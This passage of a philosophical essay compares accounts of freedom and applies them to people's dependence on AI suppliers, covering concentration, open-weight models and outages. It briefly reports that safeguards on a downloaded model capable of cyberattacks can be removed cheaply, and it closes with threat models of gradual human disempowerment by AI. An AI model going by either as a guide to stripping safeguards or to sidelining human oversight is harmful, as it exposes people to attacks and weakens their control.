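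Many economists, including Pattanaik and Xu, found counting options too crude as a measure of freedom, because it gives a choice between a red car and a blue car the same value as a choice between a car and a train. Later work has therefore tried to account for how different the options are.

The philosopher Ian Carter gave a more careful defence of measuring freedom by quantity in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argued that freedom has value apart from the value of any particular thing a person is free to do, so a measure should not give extra weight to the options we admire. He also considered which actions a person can combine, so someone who can either speak out or keep their job, but not both, is less free than someone who can do both. *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) explains that possible obstacles reduce freedom in proportion to how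 likely they are. If there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody would stop me if I tried to cross a field, I have most of the freedom to cross it, but not all.

### Sen's fasting man

A rich man who fasts and a poor man who starves may eat equally little, but the rich man could eat if he chose to. The Indian economist Amartya Sen used this example in *Development as Freedom* (1999) to explain *capability*. He used the word "functioning" for anything a person may value doing or being, such as eating well or taking part in village life. A person's capability is the range of combinations of functionings they could actually achieve.

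Unlike Berlin, Sen makes ability part of freedom. A woman who can't read has less freedom in Sen's sense, whether somebody kept her out of school or her village never had one. His account also differs from counting options, because he cares whether people have reason to value the lives open to them. He gave no fixed list of the functionings that matter and thought people should decide which ones do through public discussion.

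Sen did not object to depending on suppliers as such. Piped water makes people freer if it keeps them healthy, even if none of them could lay the pipes. But he counted "protective security", such as famine relief and unemployment benefit, among the freedoms that development should provide, so it also matters to him whether the water supply will last.

### Pettit's doorkeeper

A slave whose kindly master never gives an order suffers no interference, yet few people would call him free. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that freedom is *non-domination*. In his 1996 definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit defends the same idea in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. As the *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018)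 puts it, the capacity to interfere arbitrarily compromises freedom "even if this capacity is not exercised".

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adapts Berlin's picture of freedom as open doors. Having every door open isn't enough for freedom if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, because a person then gets through only as long as the doorkeeper is willing. Pettit's example is an employer who can legally sack people at will. A worker may never hear a harsh word from such an employer and still be careful about what they say.

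Hamilton finds the same caution among people who use the internet. A man shopping secretly for an engagement ring opens a private browser window because ring advertisements might otherwise appear on a screen his partner can see. He has changed what he does even though nobody has interfered with him. The company that controls an algorithm can dominate people, though some writers fairly point out that the algorithm itself can't, because it has no will of its own.

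Dependence raises a difficulty for Pettit, because a supplier who stops supplying may seem only to be leaving the customer alone. In 1997, Pettit argued that a pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs is almost certainly interfering with them. A baker who refuses to sell somebody a cake is not interfering in the same way, since the customer can easily do without it or buy one elsewhere. So whether a supplier has the power to interfere by refusing to sell depends on how badly the customer needs the product and where else they can get it.

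### Rousseau and two kinds of independence

Jean-Jacques Rousseau came closest to the argument that development takes away people's freedom. In his 1755 *Discourse on Inequality*, he wondered whether people would be happier with nothing to hope or fear from anybody than in their present state of "universal dependence". In *Emile*, his 1762 book on education, he distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature and does no harm to liberty, from dependence on people, which corrupts both master and slave. For example, he wrote that a child will accept being told there are no more cakes unless the child suspects a lie.

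By this standard, a farmer loses freedom by depending on a landlord's good mood but not by depending on rain. Rousseau's remedy was law rather than self-sufficiency. He thought that if laws were as hard to break as the laws of nature, relying on other people would be like relying on things. Relying on an electricity company that must supply everyone at a published price is a little like relying on rain in this respect, although customers have to pay.

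List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, use the word "independence" in a more technical sense. They call a person free to do something if relevant constraints are *robustly* absent, meaning absent both in fact and in a range of situations that could easily have come about. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) sets out their map of four accounts:

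| | Only actual constraints count | Possible constraints count too |
|---|---|---|
| Any relevant constraint | Non-interference | Independence |
| Only unjustified or arbitrary ones | Robert Nozick, Ronald Dworkin | Non-domination |

List and Valentini agree with Pettit about the kindly master but, unlike him, want to call a thief in a fair prison unfree even though the sentence is just. Pettit denies that his own view belongs in the bottom row, because by "arbitrary" he means a constraint that does not match people's own declared interests, whether or not it is morally right. List and Valentini answer that almost every democratic vote goes against somebody's declared interests, so Pettit needs a moral test to decide which interests count.

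Carter and Shnayderman object that nobody could ever be free in List and Valentini's sense. A wife could stab her sleeping husband with a kitchen knife, and a driver could run over anyone who crosses the road. These things hardly ever happen, but the wife or the driver need only decide to do them, just as the kindly master need only decide to use his whip. If improbable interference makes the slave unfree, it makes everybody unfree. Moen (2023) also concludes in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that freedom as independence is impossible.

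The objection is a good one, and it makes Pettit's account more useful for thinking about dependence. The wife with the knife would go to prison if she used it, while a company that closes a customer's account may lose only one subscription. Pettit's condition of "impunity" distinguishes the two cases. Carter and Shnayderman argue that Pettit still has a smaller version of the same problem, since somebody could always seize the state and then do as they liked.

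### Joan, Martin and Kate

Joan owns a smallholding. She can grow crops, keep goats or live mainly by fishing, and she needs nobody's permission for any of them. Martin works in a city and could live in 300 ways, from nursing to playing in a band, all of which depend on suppliers. Kate could live in 1,000 ways, because an AI system lets her do work she never trained for, but they all depend on one company that may cut off her access.

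| View of freedom | Joan | Martin | Kate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Free | Free | Free, at least until the company cuts her off |
| Number of options | Least free | In between | Most free |
| Capability | Depends on what her three lives offer | Probably freest | Many good lives, but insecure |
| Non-domination | Nobody dominates her, but her range is narrow | Mostly free | Least free |
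| Independence | Freest | In between | Least free |

Berlin would say that nobody is obstructing any of them today. He also thought that a wider area of non-interference meant more freedom, so he might consider Kate the freest for now. His answer would be less obvious if the company closed her account. If a neighbour lends Kate a ladder and takes it back the next day, she is where she was before, but if he takes it back while she is on the roof, he has trapped her. Similarly, withdrawing an AI system does little harm to someone who still has their old skills, but can leave someone who has lost them unable to manage without it.

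Measured by the number of ways they can live, Kate is much freer than Martin, and allowing for risk makes little difference. If c is the chance that the company cuts her off, she can expect to have 1,000 × (1 − c) ways to live. That is more than Martin's 300 unless c is at least 70 per cent, even if Martin's suppliers never fail. Kate also stays ahead if we count combinations. Suppose that the company closes the account of anyone who criticises it. Martin can criticise it or stay silent in each of his 300 lives, which makes 600 combinations. Kate keeps her 1,000 lives only if she stays silent, so she has 1,000 combinations instead of 2,000.

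Sen would want to know what the lives are like. If none of the three lives open to Joan includes a doctor or a school for her children, she could be the least free of the three people, though nobody has any power over her. If she lives near a good hospital and has plenty to eat, she might be freer than someone with only three options would seem. Kate has many lives she might value, but she could lose them all in an afternoon.

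For Pettit, Kate's dependence limits her freedom even before anyone cuts her off. By his "eyeball test", free people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Kate has good reason to defer to the company. Martin has less reason to fear any one supplier if he can go to another. Joan has no one to fear. But Pettit also thinks a free person needs an adequate range of choices compared with other people in the same society, and Joan's three may be too few.

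Joan is also the freest on Rousseau's account, since she depends on soil and weather rather than on other people. She is the freest on List and Valentini's account only if we ignore the neighbour who could burn down her barn.

### Traffic lights in Albania

Kate's lead in the count shows why counting is a poor way to measure freedom. In a 1979 essay, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. Traffic lights stop a Londoner many times a day, while the ban might have kept an Albanian believer from worship only once a week. By a simple count of blocked actions, Albania could be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because worship matters far more to people than crossing a junction without waiting.

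Defenders of counting reply that a state able to ban religion also blocks many other actions, so a proper count would still show more freedom in Britain. That may be right about Albania, but the reply is less useful for exit options, because a person can lose the only way of living without a supplier while gaining hundreds of ways of living with one.

Berlin himself acknowledged this problem in a note to his lecture, where he pointed out that possibilities "are not discrete entities like apples". He thought a person's freedom depends on how many possibilities they have, how easy each one is, how much it matters to their plans, how far other people deliberately open and close it, and what value society puts on it. He did not think anyone could combine these into an exact number, but he still thought it reasonable to judge that the average Swede was freer than the average Romanian.

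An option can matter a great deal even to someone who never expects to use it. Suppose that the best of Martin's 300 lives is worth 10 to him while his suppliers deliver, but that any of the 300 would be worth only 1 if they stopped. He could also live on his aunt's farm, which would be worth 6 in either case. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the suppliers stop, his prospects are worth:

- with the farm, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8
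- without the farm, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55

At a 30 per cent chance, the figures are 8.8 and 7.3. If Martin gained another 300 lives that were no better than the ones he has and relied on the same suppliers, his prospects would not improve. So losing one option can make him worse off even if the number of his options doubles. But the farm helps him only if he can run it. If he has never milked a cow, it might be worth no more than 2 to him when he needs it.

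### Lost freedom or lost ability?

Suppose two programmers can no longer write code by hand. One has forgotten how after five years of using a coding agent, and the other remembers how but has signed a contract that forbids it. Berlin would call only the second less free, since nobody is stopping the first from writing code.

Sen would call both less free, because neither can do something they may have reason to value. Pettit's answer is in between. He thinks someone who lacks the capacity for a choice isn't a candidate for freedom in it, so losing a skill removes a condition of freedom without putting anybody in control. But he adds that some of these losses are "doubly objectionable" because they make it easier for others to dominate the person. For example, Ben gained power over Ann when her skill at sewing faded, even though he did nothing to cause the loss.

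Berlin complicates his definition in a note, where he writes that a person's freedom depends partly on how easy each possibility is. By that measure, a programmer who needs a year of practice to work unaided is somewhat less free than one who could start tomorrow. He may have meant only that an option is worth less when it is difficult, but his wording implies that difficulty reduces freedom itself.

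Other people often share responsibility for the loss. The political philosopher David Miller argued in 1983 that an obstacle makes people unfree if somebody else is responsible for it, even if that person never intended it. A manager who sets deadlines that nobody can meet without AI is partly responsible when the staff get out of practice. If a programmer works alone and uses an agent because it is pleasant, nobody else is responsible. It therefore makes sense to say that the manager's staff have lost some freedom and that the lone programmer has mainly lost an ability, although they may score the same on a test of skill.

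On this reading, the fourth premise covers fewer cases than it appears to. Losing an alternative makes people less free if they had reason to value it, if someone else took it away, or if losing it leaves them at another person's mercy.

### Does a life nobody wants count?

Most people in rich countries would hate to live on what they could grow. Losing that option may seem harmless if they would never take it.

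Sen made a similar point against Pattanaik and Xu. Suppose he wants to go home from the office and can either walk or hop on one leg. Losing the right to hop would hardly matter to him, while losing the right to walk would matter a lot. Yet Pattanaik and Xu's first assumption implies that a person who can only hop is exactly as free as one who can only walk.

The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that an option should count if some reasonable person in the same position might prefer it to all the others. This rule is sensible, but it contradicts the first assumption, which implies that hopping alone and walking alone give equal freedom. If every reasonable person prefers walking, then being able to do both gives more freedom than hopping alone but the same freedom as walking alone, so the two can't be equal. Either the rule or the assumption has to be dropped, and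 there seems to be little reason to keep the assumption.

Self-sufficient farming counts as an option under Jones and Sugden's rule because some reasonable people choose something close to it, including modern homesteaders and many of the Amish. Living alone in a cave on roots and rainwater probably doesn't count. An option can also count under the rule for people who would not choose it themselves. A person who never wants to emigrate is less free if the government takes their passport, partly because they might change their mind and partly because the government knows they can't leave.

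### Wanting only what one can do

A person can also stop wanting a way of life because it is no longer open to them. Social scientists call this an *adaptive preference*. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Berlin changed his definition of freedom because of adaptive preferences, which form when people adjust what they want to what they can have. In the original version of his lecture, quoted in Mises Daily, freedom was the area where a man "can do what he wants". Berlin later realised that, under this definition, a ruler could make people free by training them to want less. Pettit gives the example of a prisoner who learns to enjoy prison life and becomes more contented, but is still not free. This is why Berlin's later definition also covers options that people don't want to take.

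Rousseau would have been less troubled, because he called a man truly free if he wants only what he is able to do. He advised people to limit their desires because they could not increase their powers indefinitely. This advice has some wisdom for anyone who can't have what they want. But if freedom is defined this way, a government could make people freer by persuading them to want less. The definition is also hard to reconcile with Rousseau's own attack on masters.

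People's tastes can change through experience as well as through adaptation to the options they have. Many people left farms because they had done the work and disliked it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster suggested testing a preference by seeing whether it changes when the lost option becomes available again. It should change if the person had only adapted to losing the option, but not if it came from experience.

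This test is harder to run when the option needs a skill. An experienced programmer who prefers working with an agent has tried both ways and could go back to writing code by hand for a week to check. Someone who has never written a program unaided would first have to spend months learning, and nearly everything is unpleasant to do badly. They may sincerely say they would hate writing code by hand, and they may be right, but they don't have the experience to know.

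### Do people in richer countries feel freer?

For more than 40 years, survey researchers have asked people how free they feel. World Values Survey interviewers ask them to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they have over how their lives turn out. In a 2008 paper, *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*, Ronald Inglehart and three colleagues used these answers to study changes in happiness from 1981 to 2007. Happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. They argued that a growing sense of free choice was a major reason, and that economic development, democracy and greater tolerance had all contributed to that sense.

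People mostly came to feel freer as their countries developed and they depended more on suppliers. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fourth premise, that such dependence makes people feel trapped. But economic growth came together with elections and more tolerant attitudes to women and gay people, so dependence might have made people feel slightly less free while other changes made them feel much freer.

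Income is also a poor predictor of the answers. In the survey's seventh round (2017 to 2022), Mexicans again reported more choice and control than people in Japan, a much richer country. Part of the gap may come from how people use a ten-point scale, since Latin Americans tend to give high scores on many questions and the Japanese tend to avoid the highest and lowest scores.

The *World Happiness Report* uses a simpler question from the polling company Gallup, which asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In recent years more than nine in ten people have said yes in both Finland and Vietnam, although Vietnam has only one legal party. In the United States the share fell from almost nine in ten in the late 2000s to about three in four in the early 2020s, although Americans had more products and services to choose from than ever. In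 Afghanistan it fell below four in ten after the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Satisfaction seems to fall sharply when a government takes freedoms away, but it responds much less predictably to anything else.

### Washing machines and wages

Married women are a better test of whether economic development widened people's choices, because their lives changed so much. About one in 20 married American women had a recorded job in 1900, and about six in ten did in 2000. The 1900 figure is too low because census-takers missed a lot of work on family farms and in boarding houses, but the change was still very large.

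Household appliances were part of the reason more women took jobs in the twentieth century. In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu built an economic model in which cheaper appliances explained more than half of the rise. Daniele Coen-Pirani, Alexis León and Steven Lugauer used census data to attribute about 40 per cent of the rise among married women in the 1960s to appliances. Other economists give more weight to women's rising wages. Appliances made it easier for a woman who wanted a job to run a home in fewer hours, but they did not automatically give her free time. Ramey found that housewives cut their hours of housework very little before 1965.

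Taryn Dinkelman found more direct evidence in South Africa, where the state electricity company connected rural homes after apartheid ended. Connecting homes was cheaper on flat land, so she used slope to separate the effect of electricity from other differences between communities. Women's employment rose by about nine percentage points within five years. These women came to rely on a power company, and they could do more than before.

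A job can also change a woman's position at home. Siwan Anderson and Mukesh Eswaran studied married women in rural Bangladesh and found that those who earned money outside the family farm had more say in household decisions. Women who worked on their husbands' farms did not, though they may have worked just as hard. A self-sufficient household can therefore contain a person who depends entirely on another member. In England, a married woman's wages legally belonged to her husband until 1870. Once she could keep them, she came to depend more on her employer and less on her husband.

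The right to leave matters even to people who stay. From the late 1960s many American states let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that domestic violence fell by about 30 per cent in states that made this change, and that fewer wives killed themselves. Some of the improvement probably came from women who left violent men. But the reform could also help women who never divorced, because the possibility of divorce gave their husbands a reason to behave better. This is good evidence for the part of the fourth premise about exit options, though the women needed a legal right and some income more than subsistence skills.

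### What people can't tell an interviewer

Stevenson and Wolfers also found that American women's reported happiness had fallen since the 1970s, in absolute terms and compared with men's. Few people would conclude from this that women had fewer choices than in 1970. Women may have come to expect more, or begun comparing themselves with different people.

Low expectations can hide a loss. Sen described a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although the widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region. They had apparently got used to poor health and no longer thought it worth mentioning. People who have got used to depending on something may likewise not mention a loss of freedom when asked about it.

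Kate would probably rate her freedom nine or ten out of ten. She has a thousand ways to live and nobody has ever refused her anything, so she has no reason to think about the company's power until the company uses it. Lost skills are just as hard to detect by asking people, since some, like the Finnish accountants, may not know what they have forgotten.

Researchers also can't compare today's survey answers with those of Ruth Henshaw's generation, and people born into dependence can't compare it with an earlier life of their own. Researchers could learn more by asking narrower questions, such as how long people could manage without their bank, phone or AI system, and what they would do instead. They could then ask a few volunteers to try going without for a month.

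## Depending on many suppliers or on one

A serious reply to the fourth premise starts from the observation that people in rich countries rely on far more strangers than their ancestors did, but can usually replace any one of them. Many people who couldn't manage a month without a bank, for example, could change banks in an afternoon. Several writers have thought that being able to switch makes people freer than those who rely on a few neighbours and a lord.

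### Diamond buckles

Smith traced this kind of freedom to trade. In a country without it, he wrote, a great landowner has nothing to exchange his surplus food for, so he feeds people with it. They can repay him only with obedience, and he becomes their judge and general. His tenants are just as dependent, because they pay only a token rent, such as a lamb, for enough land to keep a family, and he can evict them at will. Smith's example was Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland gentleman whose rents never came to more than £500 a year but who took 800 men into the rebellion of 1745.

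Once merchants brought luxuries to buy, landowners preferred to spend their wealth on themselves rather than on retainers. Smith wrote that they traded the cost of keeping a thousand men for a year for a pair of diamond buckles, and lost their power over those men. The money still helped to support jewellers and miners, but each of them had many other customers. A jeweller with 500 equal customers lost a five-hundredth of his living if he offended one of them, while a retainer who offended his lord lost all of it.

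The retainers did not choose this independence. Smith says the lords dismissed them and, to make the farms larger, also evicted tenants they no longer needed. The tenants who stayed paid higher rents, but got long leases in return and had much less to fear from the landlord. In the Highlands, trade was not the only cause, since Parliament also abolished the chiefs' private courts after the rebellion.

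### Simmel's delivery men

In *Philosophy of Money*, first published in 1900, the German sociologist Georg Simmel made the same argument about buyers. A medieval peasant depended on few people but could not replace them, whereas a city dweller depends on countless delivery men and hardly notices when one replaces another. Simmel thought the opposite of freedom was being tied to one particular master. Even when a vassal owed the same duties as a serf, he was much more independent because he could change his lord.

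Being able to pay in money also made people freer. A peasant who owed his lord honey had to keep bees, but one who owed cash could keep cattle instead. But paying in money frees people only when it replaces a more specific obligation, and the hut tax in Kenya made people less free.

Simmel admitted that workers gave up security in exchange for this freedom. A slave-owner had a selfish reason to keep his slaves fit for work, but a factory owner could replace a worker who fell ill. Simmel also saw that as people depend less on any one item, they come to depend more on that type of item as a whole. He wrote that one pin is as good as another, but that modern people could not manage without pins.

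### Hayek's spring in the desert

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek used the example of an oasis to distinguish ordinary dependence from coercion. People settle there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Then one of the two springs dries up, and they have to do whatever the owner of the other demands. Hayek called this coercion, but he thought a famous painter who charges too much for a portrait coerces nobody, because people can live without portraits.

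On this account, people can be free without owning a spring, or much else, as long as ownership is spread widely enough that they don't depend on any one person for goods or work. Hayek's worst case was a state that owned everything and employed everyone, and he quoted Leon Trotsky's description of its rule, "who does not obey shall not eat". He suggested making private monopolists of essential goods charge all customers the same price. *Hayek’s Constitution of Liberty*, a mostly sympathetic reassessment, criticises him for not explaining why sellers need the right to refuse customers in competitive markets but regulators limit that right under monopoly. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski finds Hayek's view of freedom similar in many respects to Pettit's non-domination.

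Other libertarians thought Hayek had conceded too much when he said that the manager of a mining town could tyrannise a worker he disliked. Murray Rothbard replied, in an essay in Mises Daily, that miners move to such towns voluntarily and can leave whenever they like. Rothbard overlooks that a miner who has no other trade, and whose house would be worthless without the mine, can't leave as easily as a clerk in London can.

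The historian Ronald Hamowy, in *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, imagined a host who invites a guest to a party on condition that the guest washes all the china. If the guest wants to attend enough, this seems to be coercion too under Hayek's definition. That is a problem for using the definition in law, but less of one for using it to judge dependence.

### How can people be more individual and more dependent?

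The French sociologist Émile Durkheim asked in 1893 why people come to depend more on society as they become more autonomous. He argued that specialisation changes what holds a society together. Where everyone does similar work, people are bound by shared beliefs and habits, and they punish anyone who departs from them. Specialists are bound by needing one another's different work. A doctor relies on farmers for food, but farmers have little say in how the doctor treats a fever. Durkheim called these bonds mechanical and organic solidarity, respectively (*Division of Labor, Book 1*, a teaching edition).

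Durkheim tried to measure the change through law. He expected simple societies mostly to punish offenders and specialised ones mostly to make them repair the harm. Richard Schwartz and James Miller compared 51 societies in 1964 and found something close to the reverse. Compensation was common even in simple societies, and police existed mainly in complex ones. The point about the doctor and the farmers does not depend on that evidence. But it concerns freedom from neighbours' opinions more than freedom from their economic power, and Durkheim himself thought contracts could not be fair while some people were born rich and others poor.

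### Marx and the weavers of Bolton

Karl Marx agreed that people had escaped from particular masters. In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858, he described three stages of history. At first people depend on each other personally, as serf and lord do. Then they become personally independent but all depend on the market. In the third stage, which he hoped for, they would control production together. He thought that people in the second stage were "ruled by abstractions", such as prices, that nobody had chosen or could refuse.

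The handloom weavers of Bolton show what he meant. According to the historian Eric Hobsbawm, their average wage fell from 33 shillings a week in 1795 to five and a half in the early 1830s. A weaver could leave a merchant who insulted him, but the next merchant had to sell cloth at the same market price, so he paid about as little. One weaver might save enough to become a merchant, but Marx pointed out that the whole class could not escape this way, which is the idea behind Cohen's locked room.

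Hayek would answer that nobody cut the weavers' wages to make them serve someone else's ends, so the fall affected their freedom no more than a fire or a flood would. Marx would say that people made the market, unlike the flood, and could learn to control it. He thought longing for the past was ridiculous and impersonal dependence was better than having a master. But his remedy has its own danger, because people who control production together have to act through some organisation, and if it is the only employer, they face Hayek's worst case.

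### Losing one supplier or losing them all

These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they are talking about different losses. Suppose that Kate's AI service is worth 100 to her. The best rival is worth 95, but switching would lose her 10. Having no AI would be worth 60, because she still has her old skills. If her company closes her account, she moves to the rival and is left with 85, a loss of 15. This is also the most that the company could extract from her by threatening to close the account. If every company refused her, she would lose 40.

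In general, if the service is worth v, the rival w and doing without z, and switching costs c, she loses v − max(w − c, z) when one supplier refuses her and v − z when they all do. Now suppose her skills fade until doing without AI is worth only 20:

| | Her supplier refuses her | All suppliers refuse her |
|---|---|---|
| Old skills intact | 15 | 40 |
| Old skills faded | 15 | 80 |
| Old skills faded, no rival | 80 | 80 |

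Simmel and Hayek had the first column in mind, and Marx had the second. If Kate loses all her skills, she becomes twice as dependent on the industry, but no more dependent on her own supplier as long as she can switch to a good rival.

The protection that a choice of suppliers gives depends on how many there are, how much money and effort switching takes, whether they act alike, and how well the customer could live without any of them. Suppliers can act alike without conspiring if they obey the same law or use the same equipment. If three services are each down 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three will be down together a millionth of the time. If they also share a network that is down 0.1 per cent of the time, they will all be down together about a thousand times as often.

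### Who supplies AI in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on public sale. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that they took 40, 27 and 21 per cent respectively of what businesses spent on access to language models. Regulators often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. The three largest alone give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, and American competition authorities call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The estimate is a year old, and this market changes quickly.

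The main alternative is an *open-weight* model, whose weights (numerical settings) anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese. *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, Xu's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in the summer of 2026, reports how much American companies used Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Chinese models processed an average of 4.5 per cent of these companies' tokens (small pieces of text) in the first half of 2025. Since February 2026 their share had been above 30 per cent every week, with a peak of 46 per cent.

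OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to shop around, so the share across American business is probably much lower. The Chinese models also cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. If the discount was 75 per cent and everything else sold at full price, 46 per cent of the tokens would account for only about 18 per cent of the spending.

Switching suppliers can be quick. Lindy, an American start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek in June 2026, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months. American companies had been raising the prices of their best models, and Lindy responded as Simmel's city dweller would have, by changing suppliers.

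Replacing a model takes longer if a company has adapted it and built it into its products, and for a Chinese model this can take months of work, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that if such models become widespread in the country, removing them will take years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees had in mind Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment American telephone networks are still paying to remove, although software is easier to replace than telephone masts and harder to find.

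Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told reporters that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the American ones. The gap depends on the task. Xu reports that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. A few months' lag matters little for most office work, but it may matter more to a customer whose rivals all have the newest model.

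### When access stops

When ChatGPT failed for much of the day on 10 June 2025, its users could have switched to Claude. But switching did not help on 18 November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both services for hours.

Companies also withdraw models on purpose. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut off most of the direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. The company survived by finding capacity elsewhere, but its customers had no say in the change and had done nothing to provoke it.

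In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Nobody yet relied on the model, so the restriction took away no existing tool, but it let one company decide which organisations could use the model to check their own systems. Hayek's rule of equal treatment would have been a poor remedy, because it would have required Anthropic to supply everyone, including criminals, or no one.

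The limit did not last long. The House committees report that in September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Anthropic no longer controlled who could use that ability. Having a second supplier protects customers if the first refuses to serve them, but it also gives criminals the means to carry out attacks.

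Rival suppliers sometimes forbid the same thing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that bar customers from using their services to build competing models, so a customer who dislikes this rule cannot avoid it by switching among them.

### A model on one's own machine

A downloaded model is like the C programmer's compiler. Its developer can't switch it off, raise its price or see what the user types into it. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, to handle about 80,000 customer conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs them on American service providers' computers and had not paid a Chinese developer for them. In April, the two committees noted in a letter to Airbnb's chief executive that he had said he chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

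The politicians who worry about these models accept that using them reduces one kind of dependence. In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, the chairmen listed "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" among companies' reasons for using them (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the government to oppose restrictions on Chinese models. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has a strong interest in publicising the letter.

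The chairmen reply that companies are exchanging one dependence for another. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China in its headline of trying to get American companies "addicted". New licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would not erase copies people already have, but old copies fall further behind each month. Users also can't easily check a model they have downloaded, because it may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

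Few households could run a large model. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes of memory, while a good laptop has perhaps 32. A suitable server with eight specialised chips can draw about 10 kilowatts. At full load, it would use 240 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly eight times as much as an average American home. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but are less capable.

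The chips come from even fewer suppliers than the models do. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A chip's owner depends on these companies less urgently than an online service's customer depends on its provider. If the companies stopped selling, the chip would go on working for years, and the owner would be affected when it wore out.

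Training a model is further out of reach. DeepSeek said that the main training of V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 318 years on a single chip, if one chip could do the job at all. So people can keep and adapt a model that somebody else has made, but very few could make its successor.

Even so, an old copy could be worth a lot to Kate. Suppose her skills have faded and a downloaded model is worth 70 to her. If every company refused her, she would lose 30 instead of 80. The model would not restore her skills, and she might not notice its mistakes, but no company could get much from her by threatening to refuse her.

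She could also share the cost. If a server costs $400,000, 500 households could buy one for $800 each, plus a share of the electricity and the wages of someone to look after it. They would depend on each other and on whoever ran the machine, much as the Amish depend on the neighbours who share their telephone sheds.

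## How much choice future people will keep

The 500 households who share a server can vote on which model it runs. Their grandchildren will grow up with the arrangement and may want something quite different. How much choice they have then depends on:

- how many ways of life each of them can choose from
- whether any of them can leave the systems they grew up with
- whether they can change those systems together

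Having many options, being able to leave a system and having a say in its rules don't always go together. Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967. No driver could safely switch sides alone, but parliament voted to move the whole country to the right. Kate can choose among a thousand ways to live, but she can't leave her AI company without losing them, and she has no say in how it runs. An Amish teenager has far fewer careers to choose from and would find it hard to leave, but can help decide the community's rules after baptism.

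According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over where civilisation is going. The paper defines the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence.

### When institutions stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

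Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that large institutions give people much of what they want. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee, although the farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit. People keep institutions useful partly on purpose, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. But institutions also have to look after people because they can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

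| | Why it has needed people | What could change if AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers make the goods and buy them with their wages | Wages shrink, strikes lose their force and firms make less for ordinary customers |
| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on | AI systems can create and spread ideas, including harmful ones |
| State | Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army | Governments can pay for and defend themselves without their citizens' help |

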